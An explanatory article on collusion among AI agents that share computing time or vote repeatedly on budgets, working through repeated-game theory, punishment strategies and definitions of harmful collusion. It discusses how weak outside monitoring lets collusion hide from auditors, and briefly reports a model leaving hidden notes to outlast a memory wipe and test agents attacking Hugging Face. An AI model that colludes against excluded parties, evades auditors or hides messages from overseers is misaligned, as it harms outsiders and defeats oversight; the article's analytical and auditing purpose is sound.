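# Collusion and coordination among AI agents that share resources or bargain repeatedly

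## What it means for agents to cooperate or collude without commitments

AI agents increasingly act for people, firms or departments that share a resource, and many of them deal with the same counterparts repeatedly. They can settle into a way of dividing the resource even though nothing forces them to keep to it. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1960s, mostly to explain how rival firms keep prices high when no court will enforce their agreement. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that share computing power, which DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists among the things AI systems may come to bargain over.

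In a hypothetical company, five AI agents, A to E, each serve a different department, and every Monday they divide 300 hours of computing time. A lottery picks one agent, the proposer, to put a division to a vote. The division needs three votes to pass. If it fails, the lottery picks again until a division passes.

The agents might give every department 60 hours each week. But when the lottery picks A, A can break that arrangement by offering B and C 61 hours each, an hour more than they would otherwise get, and keeping 178 for itself. A might not do this if it expects the other four to leave it with nothing for the next five Mondays.

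Suppose instead that A, B and C take 100 hours each and always leave D and E with none. They vote down whatever D or E proposes and wait until one of the three gets to propose. D could bribe A by offering it 298 hours, keeping one and giving one to E, and A's vote would carry the proposal. The prospect of five Mondays without hours could again deter A, this time because B and C would replace A with D. Equal shares benefit all five departments, while the trio's arrangement benefits three and leaves two with nothing, yet the same promise of future reward and punishment supports both.

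Game theorists call the Monday meetings a repeated game, because the same parties face the same kind of decision many times and can react to what happened before. A's grab and its acceptance of the bribe are both deviations, because A breaks the common arrangement for an immediate gain. The five empty Mondays are the punishment. Whether they deter A depends on how much it cares about later weeks. This is usually measured by the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. With δ = 0.9, an hour next Monday counts as 0.9 hours today, and an hour the Monday after counts as 0.81. Five lost weeks of 60 hours are then worth about 221 hours today, well over the 118 that A gains from the grab. With δ = 0.5 they are worth only 58, and A comes out ahead by grabbing. The same is true of the trio, where A stands to gain 198 hours from the bribe and to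 lose the equivalent of 369 at δ = 0.9, or 97 at δ = 0.5. A patient agent therefore has reason to keep to either arrangement, whether or not it is fair.

Judging whether an arrangement has changed anything also requires a competitive benchmark, the outcome expected if each agent pursued its own payoff without rewarding or punishing past conduct. In the Monday meeting, each proposer would then give hours to the two agents whose votes require the fewest, and keep the rest. Two agents would get nothing each week, but not always the same two, and if proposers choose at random among agents who would accept equally small offers, each agent averages 60 hours over time. Equal shares keep that average at 60 and remove the swings, which helps any department that cannot use 178 hours in one week or manage with none in the next. The trio raises its own members to 100 hours and reduces D and E to zero.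 A single Monday on which three agents get hours and two get none is consistent with the benchmark, so the trio can be detected only by checking whether the same two agents get none week after week.

### Promises that nobody enforces

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an act by which an actor binds itself to a course of action, so that going back on it becomes impossible or leaves the actor worse off. For the five agents, a commitment is binding when something outside them enforces it. "No binding commitment" therefore rules out an enforceable contract under which A owes D 200 hours if it joins a grab. It also rules out escrow, where a neutral party holds a deposit of hours and returns it only to agents that kept their word, and code that nobody can alter and the other agents can inspect.

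Much of the theory of AI bargaining depends on agents running code that can't be altered. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that condition their play on each other's source code. It cites a result by Moshe Tennenholtz that such agents can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Such agents can make credible commitments even if they will never interact again. An ordinary prompt is a much weaker commitment, because an agent's operator can instruct it to share equally and later rewrite the instruction, and the other agent may have no way to check either version.

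Agents without binding commitments can still make promises, remember who kept them, and use their votes to retaliate against those who didn't. Economists call it explicit collusion if A, B and C arrange the exclusion of D and E in messages, and tacit collusion if they arrive at it by watching and responding to each other's votes. B cannot take A to court for breaking either kind of arrangement.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, calls collusion among firms a "self-enforcing contract". Each firm must find it in its own interest to comply at all times, and the penalty must be credible, which means that the punishers must want to carry it out when the time comes. In the equal-shares arrangement they have a reason to, because the four agents that shut A out divide its hours and get 75 each instead of 60. But A will try to win two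 of them back with a better offer the next time the lottery picks it, so they must also expect to lose something by accepting. This is difficult to arrange when a fixed budget is divided by vote, since some agents can always be won over with a larger share.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports an experiment called CoopEval, in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in games where private and common interest conflict. On a scale where 0 means that everyone betrays everyone and 1 is the cooperative outcome, the models averaged 0.072 when they met once with nothing added to support cooperation. Letting the same models meet over several rounds raised the score to 0.587, closing more than half of the gap to 1 without any enforcement. Contracts, with payments that depended on what each player did, raised it to 0.801. In theory, either repetition or contracts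 can support any outcome that every player strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the single game. Tewolde suggests that models find the changed incentives easier to understand in a contract, but warns that the scores are specific to the implementations tested.

### What agents see and what an auditor sees

An agent can punish another's action only if it notices it. Observability, or monitoring, is what anyone can see of each agent's actions, but the term "monitoring" has caused some confusion. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that game theorists use it for what the players learn about each other. Monitoring is public if all players receive the same signals, private if each receives its own, and imperfect if the signals do not fully reveal what happened. In AI security, the term refers to an outside party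 watching the agents through their messages or the numerical states inside the models.

What the agents see at the Monday meeting can differ completely from what the company's auditor sees. The company might publish every vote, publish only the final division of hours, or tell each agent only its own hours. In the last case, A can sell its vote to D, and B and C will know only that they got nothing. Whichever option the company chooses, its auditor might have the full log of votes and messages or just a monthly total per department.

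These two kinds of observability also tend to have opposite effects on collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) argues that collusion needs strong monitoring inside the group, to catch cheats, and thrives when outside monitoring is weak. Its example is sealed bids in public tenders, which make a cartel harder to hold together because a member can undercut the others without immediate detection. A company that published every vote for transparency would help its auditor, but it would also help B and C keep A in line. Sealing the votes would also weaken the equal-shares arrangement, which depends on catching deviators as much as the trio does.

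If the threat of punishment works, no agent deviates and none is punished. Even a complete record of the trio would then show only the same division every Monday and no retaliation, so an auditor would have to infer from that pattern what A expects to happen if it takes the bribe. Tests for collusion therefore have to work even when no punishment has been observed.

### How AI agents differ from people

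Counterparts can only guess at a person's patience, which comes from temperament and circumstances, but an AI agent's patience comes largely from its instructions and training. An operator who tells A to get the most work done this week has in effect given it a δ near zero, however much the department cares about next month. Hadfield and Koh observe that people often want a delegate who is less desperate for agreement than they are, and that designers can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than anyone can choose a human delegate's.

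Language models seem to consider how long a game will last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), roughly three-quarters of the rationales models wrote for their moves in repeated games referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the length of the game or the chance that it would end. But a written rationale is weak evidence of what produced the move. Hadfield and Koh also cite researchers who question whether language models have stable preferences at all, so a δ that fits an agent's conduct in one setting may not fit its conduct in another.

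Agents can also meet far more often than people do. If the five agents divided their hours every minute, they would go through 10,080 rounds a week, and a δ of 0.9 per week would become about 0.99999 per round. A deviator would gain for only one minute before the others could respond. Human supervisors do not speed up in the same way, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that automated traders already act much faster than the people who oversee them, which makes it harder to step in when something goes wrong.

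People can neither keep their memories perfectly nor erase them at will, but an operator can preserve an AI agent's record of past meetings word for word or wipe it every night. An agent cannot punish a deviation it has no record of. Agents may also try to influence what they remember. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

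An agent's identity is about as unstable as its memory. Developers can copy, modify or restart an agent very easily, as Idowu and colleagues stress, and a small change to the model may reset its reputation. If A betrays B and C on Monday and its department installs a slightly altered version on Tuesday, B and C have to decide whether the five-week exclusion still applies.

All five agents may run the same model. An agent that knows this might reason that the others will choose as it does, and cooperate for that reason alone, even in a one-off interaction. Tewolde reports that current models generally cooperate more when told that they resemble their counterpart, but that it makes little difference whether the similarity score comes from a meaningful comparison or an arbitrary one. Shared training also makes explicit and tacit collusion harder to distinguish, because it can lead two copies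 of a model to act alike without communicating or reacting to each other.

### When cooperation counts as collusion

Suppose A, B and C started excluding D and E after a few Mondays without ever discussing it. They vote in the open, and no human asked them to exclude anyone. Whether this is collusion depends on whose definition one uses.

Harrington defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a rival for keeping prices above the competitive level and punish it for departing from those prices. High prices alone don't count as collusion, since a government price floor would produce them too. This account works well for markets, where the public wants sellers to compete and a scheme that stops them hurts customers almost by definition. It works less well for the budget, because equal shares also depend on rewards and punishments.

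US competition law also requires an agreement, and courts have almost always wanted evidence of overt communication. Harrington argues that pricing software that learns to collude on its own therefore does not violate the main American statute. He imagines two managers who each adopt a learning algorithm, unaware that the other has done so, and see their profits rise. By analogy, the silent trio would not violate the statute either.

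*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) describes colluding agents as ones that "secretly coordinate" against the designer's intended rules and profit at others' expense. The secrecy condition would seem to exclude the trio, because its votes are open. But the definition also includes tacit coordination that emerges from shared incentives without direct communication, and it is hard to see what such agents would be keeping secret.

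*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, defines collusion more formally. As Rose and colleagues restate it, the definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. One pattern of joint behaviour is weakly collusive relative to another if two or more colluders all do better under it and every victim does worse. It is strongly collusive if both patterns are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own conduct alone. Relative to equal shares, the trio's behaviour is at least weakly collusive, because three agents each go from 60 hours to 100 and the other two each go from 60 to none.

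Rose and colleagues object that this still requires knowing what each agent values, and a language model's values may not be well defined. They would rather have an outside party, such as the platform's operator, judge which actions are harmful. They point to the 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack left no agent worse off but harmed Hugging Face, which was not a player. Their own definition requires communication, but it counts watching another agent's past actions as communication, so the trio would qualify if the company regards the exclusion as harmful. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of cooperating agents, instead defines a coalition as colluding when it steers the group away from the system's intended objective while still taking part in the common procedure.

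Harm is the most workable test for collusion among AI agents. Intent is hard to ascribe to simple trading programs, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, and agents that can cooperate without messages leave no agreement to find. So cooperation counts as collusion when it harms those outside the arrangement or undermines the purpose of the system in which the agents work. If copies of one model crowd out D and E only through shared habit, and none of them passes up a gain, they cause harm without cooperating. They are therefore not colluding, though their records may look identical to those of agents that are.

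The test also requires someone to decide what the system is for. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem, and it arises in the budget example too. If the company wants its hours to go where they produce the most, and D and E have nothing worth running this quarter, then leaving them out may be right. Equal shares can also fail the test. Suppose all five agents learn to use up their 60 hours each on pointless jobs so that management doesn't cut the budget. Every department keeps its allocation, and the company pays for 300 hours it did not need.

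## Theory: sharing a resource again and again

Game theorists can calculate how patient agents must be for an arrangement to last, whether or not it is fair. In the simplest case, two agents, A and B, share a processor every week. Each can hold back or overload the processor with jobs. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of useful work. If only one overloads it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both overload it, the processor becomes so slow that each gets only 1.

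Each agent gets more by overloading the processor, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two agents that met only once would both overload the processor and get 1 each.

### How patient the agents must be

Suppose both agents use a trigger strategy. They hold back until someone overloads the processor, and from then on they both overload it every week for good. Write c for the payoff from joint restraint, d for the payoff from deviating and p for the payoff under punishment. An agent that keeps to the arrangement gets c every week, and because each week counts δ times as much as the one before, the whole stream is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). An agent that deviates gets d once and p every week afterwards, worth d + δp/(1 − δ). It has no reason to deviate if

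c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. For the processor it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so restraint lasts if the agents value next week's payoff at least half as much as this week's. Deviating later doesn't help, since an agent faces the same comparison whenever it deviates.

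The agents must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Here they would be, because once each expects the other to overload the processor, overloading is its best reply. But the threat works only if each agent switches to overloading after its own deviation as well as the other's. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, examines a naive version in which each agent punishes only the other's deviations. After B deviates, this rule has B hold back the following week while A overloads the processor. B would not follow it, because holding back leaves B with nothing when overloading would give it 1.

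Under permanent punishment, a single mistake would end the arrangement. The agents could instead overload the processor for k weeks and then go back to holding back. An agent that deviates still gains 2 at once but now loses 2 in each of those k weeks, so restraint requires δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. With two weeks of punishment, δ must be at least about 0.62. One week would not deter an agent that discounts the future at all (δ < 1), because the loss only equals the gain and arrives a week later.

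A one-week punishment fails in this example because of the particular payoffs. In *ECO2030* (Osborne 2018), a deviator gets 4 instead of the 5 in this example, so it gains 1 by deviating and loses 2 in each week of punishment. One week is then enough if δ is at least 0.5. In general, a one-week punishment can work only if the weekly loss c − p is larger than the gain d − c.

| Weeks of punishment | Lowest δ if deviating pays 5 | Lowest δ if deviating pays 4 |
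|---|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Three weeks of punishment provides most of the benefit of permanent punishment, so agents lose little by forgiving, provided they don't do it immediately. Tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the other side's last move, does worse than its reputation suggests. After one deviation, two agents that follow it take turns exploiting each other indefinitely. Slantchev shows that in his version of the game they would be willing to do this only if δ is exactly 0.5, and that if the payoff from deviating is slightly larger, they wouldn't be willing at any δ.

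### What patience makes possible

A and B could sustain arrangements other than both holding back every week. For example, B might hold back every week while A overloads the processor every second week. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. This is much worse for B than equal restraint, but still better than the 1 it would get if the arrangement collapsed. B has reason to comply if its δ is at least about 0.84.

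Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved the general result that agents who are patient enough can sustain any achievable division of payoffs that gives each of them more than a given equilibrium of the single game does. They sustain it by threatening to revert to that equilibrium, and may need to alternate between outcomes to achieve the division. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, replaced the equilibrium payoff with a minimum that is often lower, the worst payoff the others can force on an agent that responds as well as it can. For the processor the two minimums are equal, because an agent that always overloads it gets at least 1.

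Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Fudenberg and Maskin's version assumes that the game has no known last round and that every agent sees what the others did. With three or more agents, it also assumes that payoffs can vary independently of each other. This last condition makes punishment credible. In their proof, the other agents hold a deviator to its floor for long enough to cancel its gain. Any agent that fails to help punish the deviator is punished next, and those that do help get slightly more afterwards than they would have otherwise. The agents can provide this extra payoff only if they can reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator.

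Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where agents can't punish each other in the way the theorem requires. Three agents each choose between two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they get 0 as well. Because all three always get the same payoff, the two can't be rewarded later without rewarding the third equally. No credible equilibrium of the repeated game gives the agents less than 1/4 on average, even though any one of them can be held to 0 in a single round. AI agents that all maximise one team score would be in the same position. They have no conflict of interest, but they also can't punish each other in this way.

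It also matters whether the agents know which round is the last. If A and B know that the company will scrap the processor after week 50, neither has anything to lose by overloading it that week. Restraint in week 49 then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare extend this result to every game that has a single equilibrium when played once. A weekly chance of ending does much less damage to cooperation than a known final week. If that chance is 10%, an agent with a δ of 0.95 acts as though its δ were 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is still well above the critical 0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a small chance of facing an irrational counterpart can restore cooperation in a long game with a known end, though the outcome depends on the kind of irrationality.

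The folk theorem describes which outcomes patient agents can sustain, but it doesn't predict which one they will reach. Overloading the processor every week is an equilibrium at every δ. Equal restraint and the lopsided deal that favours A are also equilibria when δ is high enough. Slantchev finds it troubling that game theory offers no way to choose among them. Economists usually pick an efficient and symmetric equilibrium, but he thinks the justification for that choice comes from outside the theory. The problem is worse for agents that meet every minute, because their δ per round is so close to 1 that the need for patience rules out almost nothing.

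The proofs also don't show how agents would find such an equilibrium. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) describes folk theorems as exercises in design, in which the theorist looks for strategies that would work if everyone played them. Simple learning programs may never find such strategies. Compte studies Q-learning, in which a program keeps updating an estimate of each action's long-run value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally experiments. Two such programs can get stuck in mutual defection, because both must experiment at the same time to leave it.

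*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that independent Q-learners that remember a limited number of past rounds can settle, with high probability, on nearly any payoffs the folk theorem allows. The result requires the learners to start with estimates close to those that support the equilibrium in question. It therefore shows that a collusive arrangement can survive learning once it is nearly in place, but doesn't establish how often learners without such starting estimates would arrive at one.

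### Taking turns

Some resources lose most of their value when agents split them. Suppose the processor can run only one large job a week. If one agent claims the weekly slot and the other waits, the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. If both claim it, their jobs interfere and each gets 2. The obvious arrangement is to take turns, with the threat that if either agent claims the slot out of turn, both will claim it every week from then on.

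The agent whose turn it is gains nothing by deviating. The waiting agent gets 0 this week, 10 next week, 0 the week after and so on, which is worth 10δ/(1 − δ²). If it claims the slot now, it gets 2 this week and 2 every week after, worth 2/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good if 10δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.25.

This is half the patience that joint restraint required, mainly because an agent that uses the slot out of turn collides with the holder and gets only 2. The required δ rises with the payoff from a collision. If colliding agents got 4 each, the waiting agent would need a δ of about 0.67, and at 5 each they would gain nothing by alternating. Taking turns can also be worthwhile when sharing is possible. Osborne gives a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint pays 3 each but a lone deviator gets 7, so patient agents do better by taking turns to exploit each other,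 for an average of 3.5.

The agents still have to settle who goes first. At δ = 0.25, the first agent's stream of payoffs is worth four times the second's, but at δ = 0.95 it is worth only about 5% more. Patient agents therefore have much less reason to argue over the order and could settle it with a coin toss.

### Turns in place of payments

Strict alternation ignores how much each agent needs the slot in a given week. Suppose each agent's job is equally likely to be urgent, worth 10, or routine, worth 4, and only the agent itself knows which. In one week out of four, on average, the agent holding the slot has a routine job while the other has an urgent one. If the agents could pay each other, the agent with the urgent job would buy the slot. Without payments, it can only say that its job is urgent, and it has an incentive to say that even when the job is routine.

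Future turns can take the place of money. The holder can lend its turn to the other agent in return for the following week's. Before an agent knows what its next job will be, a turn next week is worth 7 on average, or 7δ today. An agent with an urgent job gains by giving that up for 10 now. An agent with a routine job would get only 4, which is a bad trade if δ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Above the same threshold, a holder with a routine job gains by lending. Sufficiently patient agents therefore have no reason to exaggerate, as long as the threat of ending the rotation ensures that borrowers repay.

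Cartels face this problem when each firm's costs are private and change from one period to the next. They would like the firm with the lowest costs to make the sale, but every firm wants to sell. In the most profitable schemes in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001), high-cost firms give up sales today in return for a larger expected share of the market later. When costs can take only certain distinct values and δ is above some threshold less than 1, the firms earn as much as they would if they could see each other's costs.

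Bidders in auction cartels similarly take turns to win, which shifts payoffs among them without any money changing hands (Aoyagi 2007). Aoyagi (2007) reports that in 2001 Japan's Fair Trade Commission issued warnings to 928 firms in 33 cases of collusion over public contracts, and that in every case the firms had agreed on the winner beforehand. Aoyagi (2003) shows that if bidders' valuations are private and independent, a rotation that takes past reports into account earns them strictly more than any scheme based only on their current reports.

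These schemes let the participants talk. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004), in *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions*, find that bidders who can't communicate and have little public information about past auctions can still do better than by simply taking turns, but can't capture the full gain from colluding. Taking turns also requires the agents to know whose turn it is. Blume and Heidhues (2008), in *Modeling Tacit Collusion in Auctions*, consider bidders who are anonymous until they first win. They find that collusion is impossible if strategies never distinguish one bidder from another, but that if strategies can use the identities revealed by winning, sufficiently patient bidders can overcome nearly all of the disadvantage of not communicating. An operator that kept giving its agents new identities would therefore disrupt both fair and unfair turn-taking.

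Future turns work less well as compensation if agents' needs hardly change. An agent whose jobs are always routine has little use for an extra turn next week, and giving it one wastes another slot on a routine job. *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) considers the extreme case in which firms' costs, which play the role of needs here, never change. For a broad class of cost distributions, patient firms then do best by all charging the same price and splitting the market equally, even though some could supply it more cheaply.

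### Resources that run out and groups that grow

Unused processor time does not carry over to the next week, and overloading the processor does no lasting damage. With fish stocks and aquifers, however, what the agents take today reduces what is left tomorrow. The game then changes from round to round, so the folk theorem as stated does not apply directly.

Suppose the earlier payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 describe a fishery, and every week in which both agents overfish permanently cuts all later payoffs by a fifth. With δ = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30 to each agent. For a resource that renews fully, two weeks of mutual punishment followed by restraint are worth 26.2, so the punisher loses 3.8 by carrying out the threat. In the fishery, the same punishment is worth only about 17.3, so the punisher loses 12.7. The deviator loses just as much, which makes the threat a stronger deterrent if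 the deviator believes it. But both agents also have a stronger interest in calling the punishment off, and the threat does little to deter a deviator that expects this.

Fudenberg and Maskin analyse a related difficulty in a game without a stock, where the punisher loses 2 per round while its victim gets 0. Threatening reluctant punishers with ever longer punishments fails, because agents that discount the future give little weight to distant rounds. In their solution for two players, both suffer for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. The agents accept the punishment because they expect cooperation to follow. They have much less to return to if the punishment has ruined a fishery, and if the stock is likely to collapse anyway, their situation is close to having a known last round.

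Adding agents also usually makes restraint harder. Suppose n agents divide a resource equally, and any one of them can take all of it for one week, after which everyone gets nothing. Then c is 1/n of the total, d is the total and p is zero, so the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n. It rises from 0.5 with two agents to 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten, because each agent has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking the others' shares.

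In a rotation, more agents also mean a longer wait. If five agents take turns at the slot worth 10, each must wait through four weeks between turns. If taking the slot out of turn still yields 2 at first, and a five-way collision leaves each agent with 0.8, the critical discount factor is about 0.76, compared with 0.25 for two agents.

The number of agents matters less if a deviator can take only a little more than its share. An agent with a share of 60 hours of computing time and enough work for 65 can gain only 5 hours by deviating, whether it shares with one other agent or twenty.

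## Theory: voting again and again on who gets what

An agent can overload a processor on its own, but at the Monday meeting it needs two others' votes to take more than its share, and it has to give them some of the same 300 hours in return. The standard model of this kind of bargaining comes from *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989). As at the Monday meeting, a lottery picks the proposer and a majority must approve the division. The model allows any odd number of members, n, and bargaining ends once a division passes. Each failed vote causes a delay, after which every share is worth only δ times as much.

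### The price of a vote

Suppose the processor sits idle while the agents argue, so every failed vote wastes a tenth of the remaining hours. Then δ, the share of the budget left after waiting for another vote, is 0.9. Here δ is separate from how much the agents care about next Monday.

The outcome is easy to work out if the agents use stationary strategies, meaning that each agent acts the same way whenever the present situation is the same, regardless of history. All five agents have equal prospects before the lottery, so if the first proposal always passes and uses up the budget, each expects a fifth of it. An agent that helps vote a proposal down then expects a fifth of a smaller budget, or δ/5 of the original, so it votes for any proposal that gives it at least that much. The proposer needs two votes besides its own. It offers δ/5 to two agents chosen at random, offers the other two nothing,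 and keeps the remaining 1 − 2δ/5.

At δ = 0.9, the proposer offers each of two agents 18% of the budget, or 54 hours, for their votes and keeps 192 hours. These three agents form a minimum winning coalition, the smallest group whose votes pass a proposal. Each agent has a one in five chance of proposing and a two in five chance of being offered 54 hours for its vote. Its expected share is therefore 0.2 × 192 + 0.4 × 54 = 60 hours, which matches the expectation used to derive the split. This split is the competitive benchmark for the Monday meeting.

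The proposer gets so much because it gives two agents slightly less than their average share and keeps the entire share of the other two. When agents lose less by waiting, the proposer has to give them more for their votes. At δ = 0.5 it gives each of the two agents 30 hours and keeps 240, while at δ = 1 it gives each of them 60 and keeps 180. The proposer's share, 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n), is smaller in larger groups but never falls below half.

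A better chance of proposing can leave an agent worse off. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), a set of lecture notes on the model, shows this for a version with only two rounds. Suppose A has a 24% chance of proposing, the others have 19% each, and the agents lose the budget if the second vote fails. The second proposer could then take everything, so to win A's vote in the first round, a proposer must offer it 24% of what would remain after a delay, compared with 19% for any other agent. The other agents therefore offer A nothing when they propose. With δ = 0.9, A averages about 47 hours and each of the others about 63.

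These results assume a closed rule, under which nobody can amend a proposal. Baron and Ferejohn also consider an open rule, under which the lottery picks another agent after the first proposal. That agent can either call a vote or propose a rival division. An agent that would get nothing under the first proposal proposes its own division. To reduce that risk, the proposer may give hours to more agents than it needs for a majority. Some meetings are still delayed when the lottery picks an agent that the proposer left out.

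### How punishment can support any division

If the agents can react to past proposals and votes, many more outcomes are possible. Baron and Ferejohn's second result, as the lecture notes give it, is that a group of at least five can sustain any division of the budget if

δ > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)).

The threshold is 0.875 for five members and 0.75 for seven, and it approaches 0.5 in very large groups. *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem* (Cho and Duggan, 2007) describes the result as covering groups of three or more, but the formula gives 1.25 for three members, which no discount factor can exceed.

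Suppose the agents are meant to split the hours equally, with 60 each. Every proposer should propose this split, and everyone should vote for it. If A instead proposes to keep 178 hours and give B and C 61 each, the agents vote this down. The failed vote wastes 30 hours, and the next proposer should divide the remaining 270 equally among the four agents other than A. B and C then get 67.5 hours each, more than A offered.

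A could try a larger bribe, keeping 62 hours and offering B and C 119 each. Defeating this offer takes three votes, which the group can get by rewarding one of the bribed agents for refusing. The next proposer should give C 120 hours and D and E 75 each. C gets one hour more than A offered, and D and E do much better. B would have preferred the bribe, but C, D and E outvote B. A ends up with nothing instead of 60 hours. If the next proposer proposes anything else, the agents treat that as a new deviation and shut that proposer out instead.

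Voters also have no reason to reject equal shares. If a majority did, the next proposer would propose the same division again, with fewer hours left to divide.

Delay must not shrink the total too much, because the rewards for refusing a bribe come out of what is left. If a failed vote wasted half the hours, A could keep 62 and offer the others 59.5 each. Any three agents that refused would have only 150 hours to share, so at least one would do better by accepting. If δ is above Baron and Ferejohn's threshold, enough is left for the rewards whatever division the group wants to protect. Some divisions survive at a lower δ, and the stationary outcome survives at any δ.

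The threshold here falls as the group grows, because a deviating proposer has to spread its bribes over more members and the group needs to reward only enough of them to vote the proposal down. In the shared-resource examples, by contrast, adding agents usually made restraint harder.

These punishments sometimes depend on agents that don't care whether they carry them out. If the lottery picks A again after its grab, A should propose the division that leaves it with nothing. The others would vote down anything else, so A gains nothing by refusing, but it gains nothing by complying either. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* calls such punishments only weakly credible. A second objection in the notes is that the agents need a complete history of the bargaining. In a parliament, δ may represent a member's chance of re-election, and newcomers may not know what happened before they arrived. A newly installed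 AI agent would also lack this history unless someone gave it the record.

### When there is a new budget every week

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, members divide one budget and then stop. Every reward and punishment comes from what would happen after a failed vote, and nobody can retaliate once a division passes. The Monday meeting repeats every week, so B and C can also punish A at the next one.

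Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020), in *Persistence of power*, analyse this repeated version. The members divide one budget using Baron and Ferejohn's procedure and then start on the next. The discount factor δ still applies to another vote on the same budget, and a second discount factor, γ, applies to the following budget.

If agents use stationary strategies, repeating the game doesn't change how they bargain over each budget. An agent considering an offer expects the same from all later budgets whether or not this vote passes, so those budgets don't affect its vote. A proposer must still offer δ/n for each vote it needs, and it still picks its partners at random. A trio that excludes D and E every Monday therefore can't arise from symmetric stationary strategies.

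It can arise if the agents remember a single name. Agranov and colleagues prove that agents can sustain any sequence of divisions even if all they know about the past is who deviated most recently. Their construction works like a blacklist with room for one name:

- While the list is empty, every proposer proposes the agreed division, and just enough agents vote for it.
- An agent that makes a different proposal, or votes differently from how it should, goes on the list and replaces any name already there.
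- While an agent is on the list, every proposer gives it nothing and divides the hours among the others. The listed agent must do the same if the lottery picks it.

The agents need to know only who deviated last, not what that agent did or when. An agent that refuses to join the punishment becomes the latest deviator and is punished instead. The agents can infer who deviated last from the most recent round, if they can see who deviated in it or whom the others excluded. An operator that deletes every record except that round's may therefore leave the agents with enough information to keep excluding someone.

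How patient the agents must be depends on whether one bribed vote can pass a proposal. In a group of three, it can. An agent might receive the whole budget for its vote and then get nothing in later rounds. If it refuses, the briber goes on the list, and the remaining two share this budget after a delay and every later one. Refusing is at least as good if

½(δ + γ/(1 − γ)) ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.9, γ must be at least about 0.52. Agranov and colleagues find that any γ above zero is enough in groups of five or more. A needs both B and C to accept its offer, but B and C each expect the other to refuse. If only one of them votes for the offer, that agent gains nothing and goes on the list.

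This stability is weaker than it sounds, because it considers only agents that deviate alone. Suppose A offers B and C 119 hours each and γ is 0.1. If they refuse, they can expect 67.5 hours each this week and 75 in later weeks, worth about 76 hours each in total. Both would be better off accepting, even if one of them went on the list permanently. They refuse only because each fears the other will, and a short exchange of messages could remove that fear.

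The trio faces a similar problem with E. If D offers A 298 hours and E one hour, E has nothing to lose by voting for the proposal, so A's vote decides whether it passes. If A refuses, it can expect 90 hours this week, after the delay, and 100 in every later week. If A accepts, it gets 298 hours today and nothing after that. A refuses only if γ is at least about 0.68. So a trio of AI agents that give little weight to later weeks could break up as soon as D makes a large enough offer, even though the theorem allows it to last.

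Agranov and colleagues also let a proposer keep its position for the next budget if a majority agrees. Agents with stationary strategies always vote the proposer out, because the lottery for a new proposer gives each of them a chance at the proposer's share. Agents that remember the latest deviator can keep the same proposer indefinitely, as many groups of people did in the accompanying experiment.

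### Voting on a single setting

Agents may also vote on a single number, such as the hour when nightly maintenance begins. Suppose five agents, A to E, prefer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 a.m. respectively, and each likes an hour less the further it is from its own choice. The median choice, C's 3 a.m., would win a head-to-head vote against any other hour, because at least three agents would prefer it. No division of the 300-hour budget can beat every other division in this way, because some three agents can always vote to take hours from the other two.

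Cho and Duggan (2007) prove that patience then has the opposite effect to the one in the folk theorem. They use a version of Baron and Ferejohn's procedure in which the agents vote one after another and see each earlier vote. As the agents become very patient, every proposal that can pass moves towards the median, even if the agents remember everything and try to reward or punish each other for past votes.

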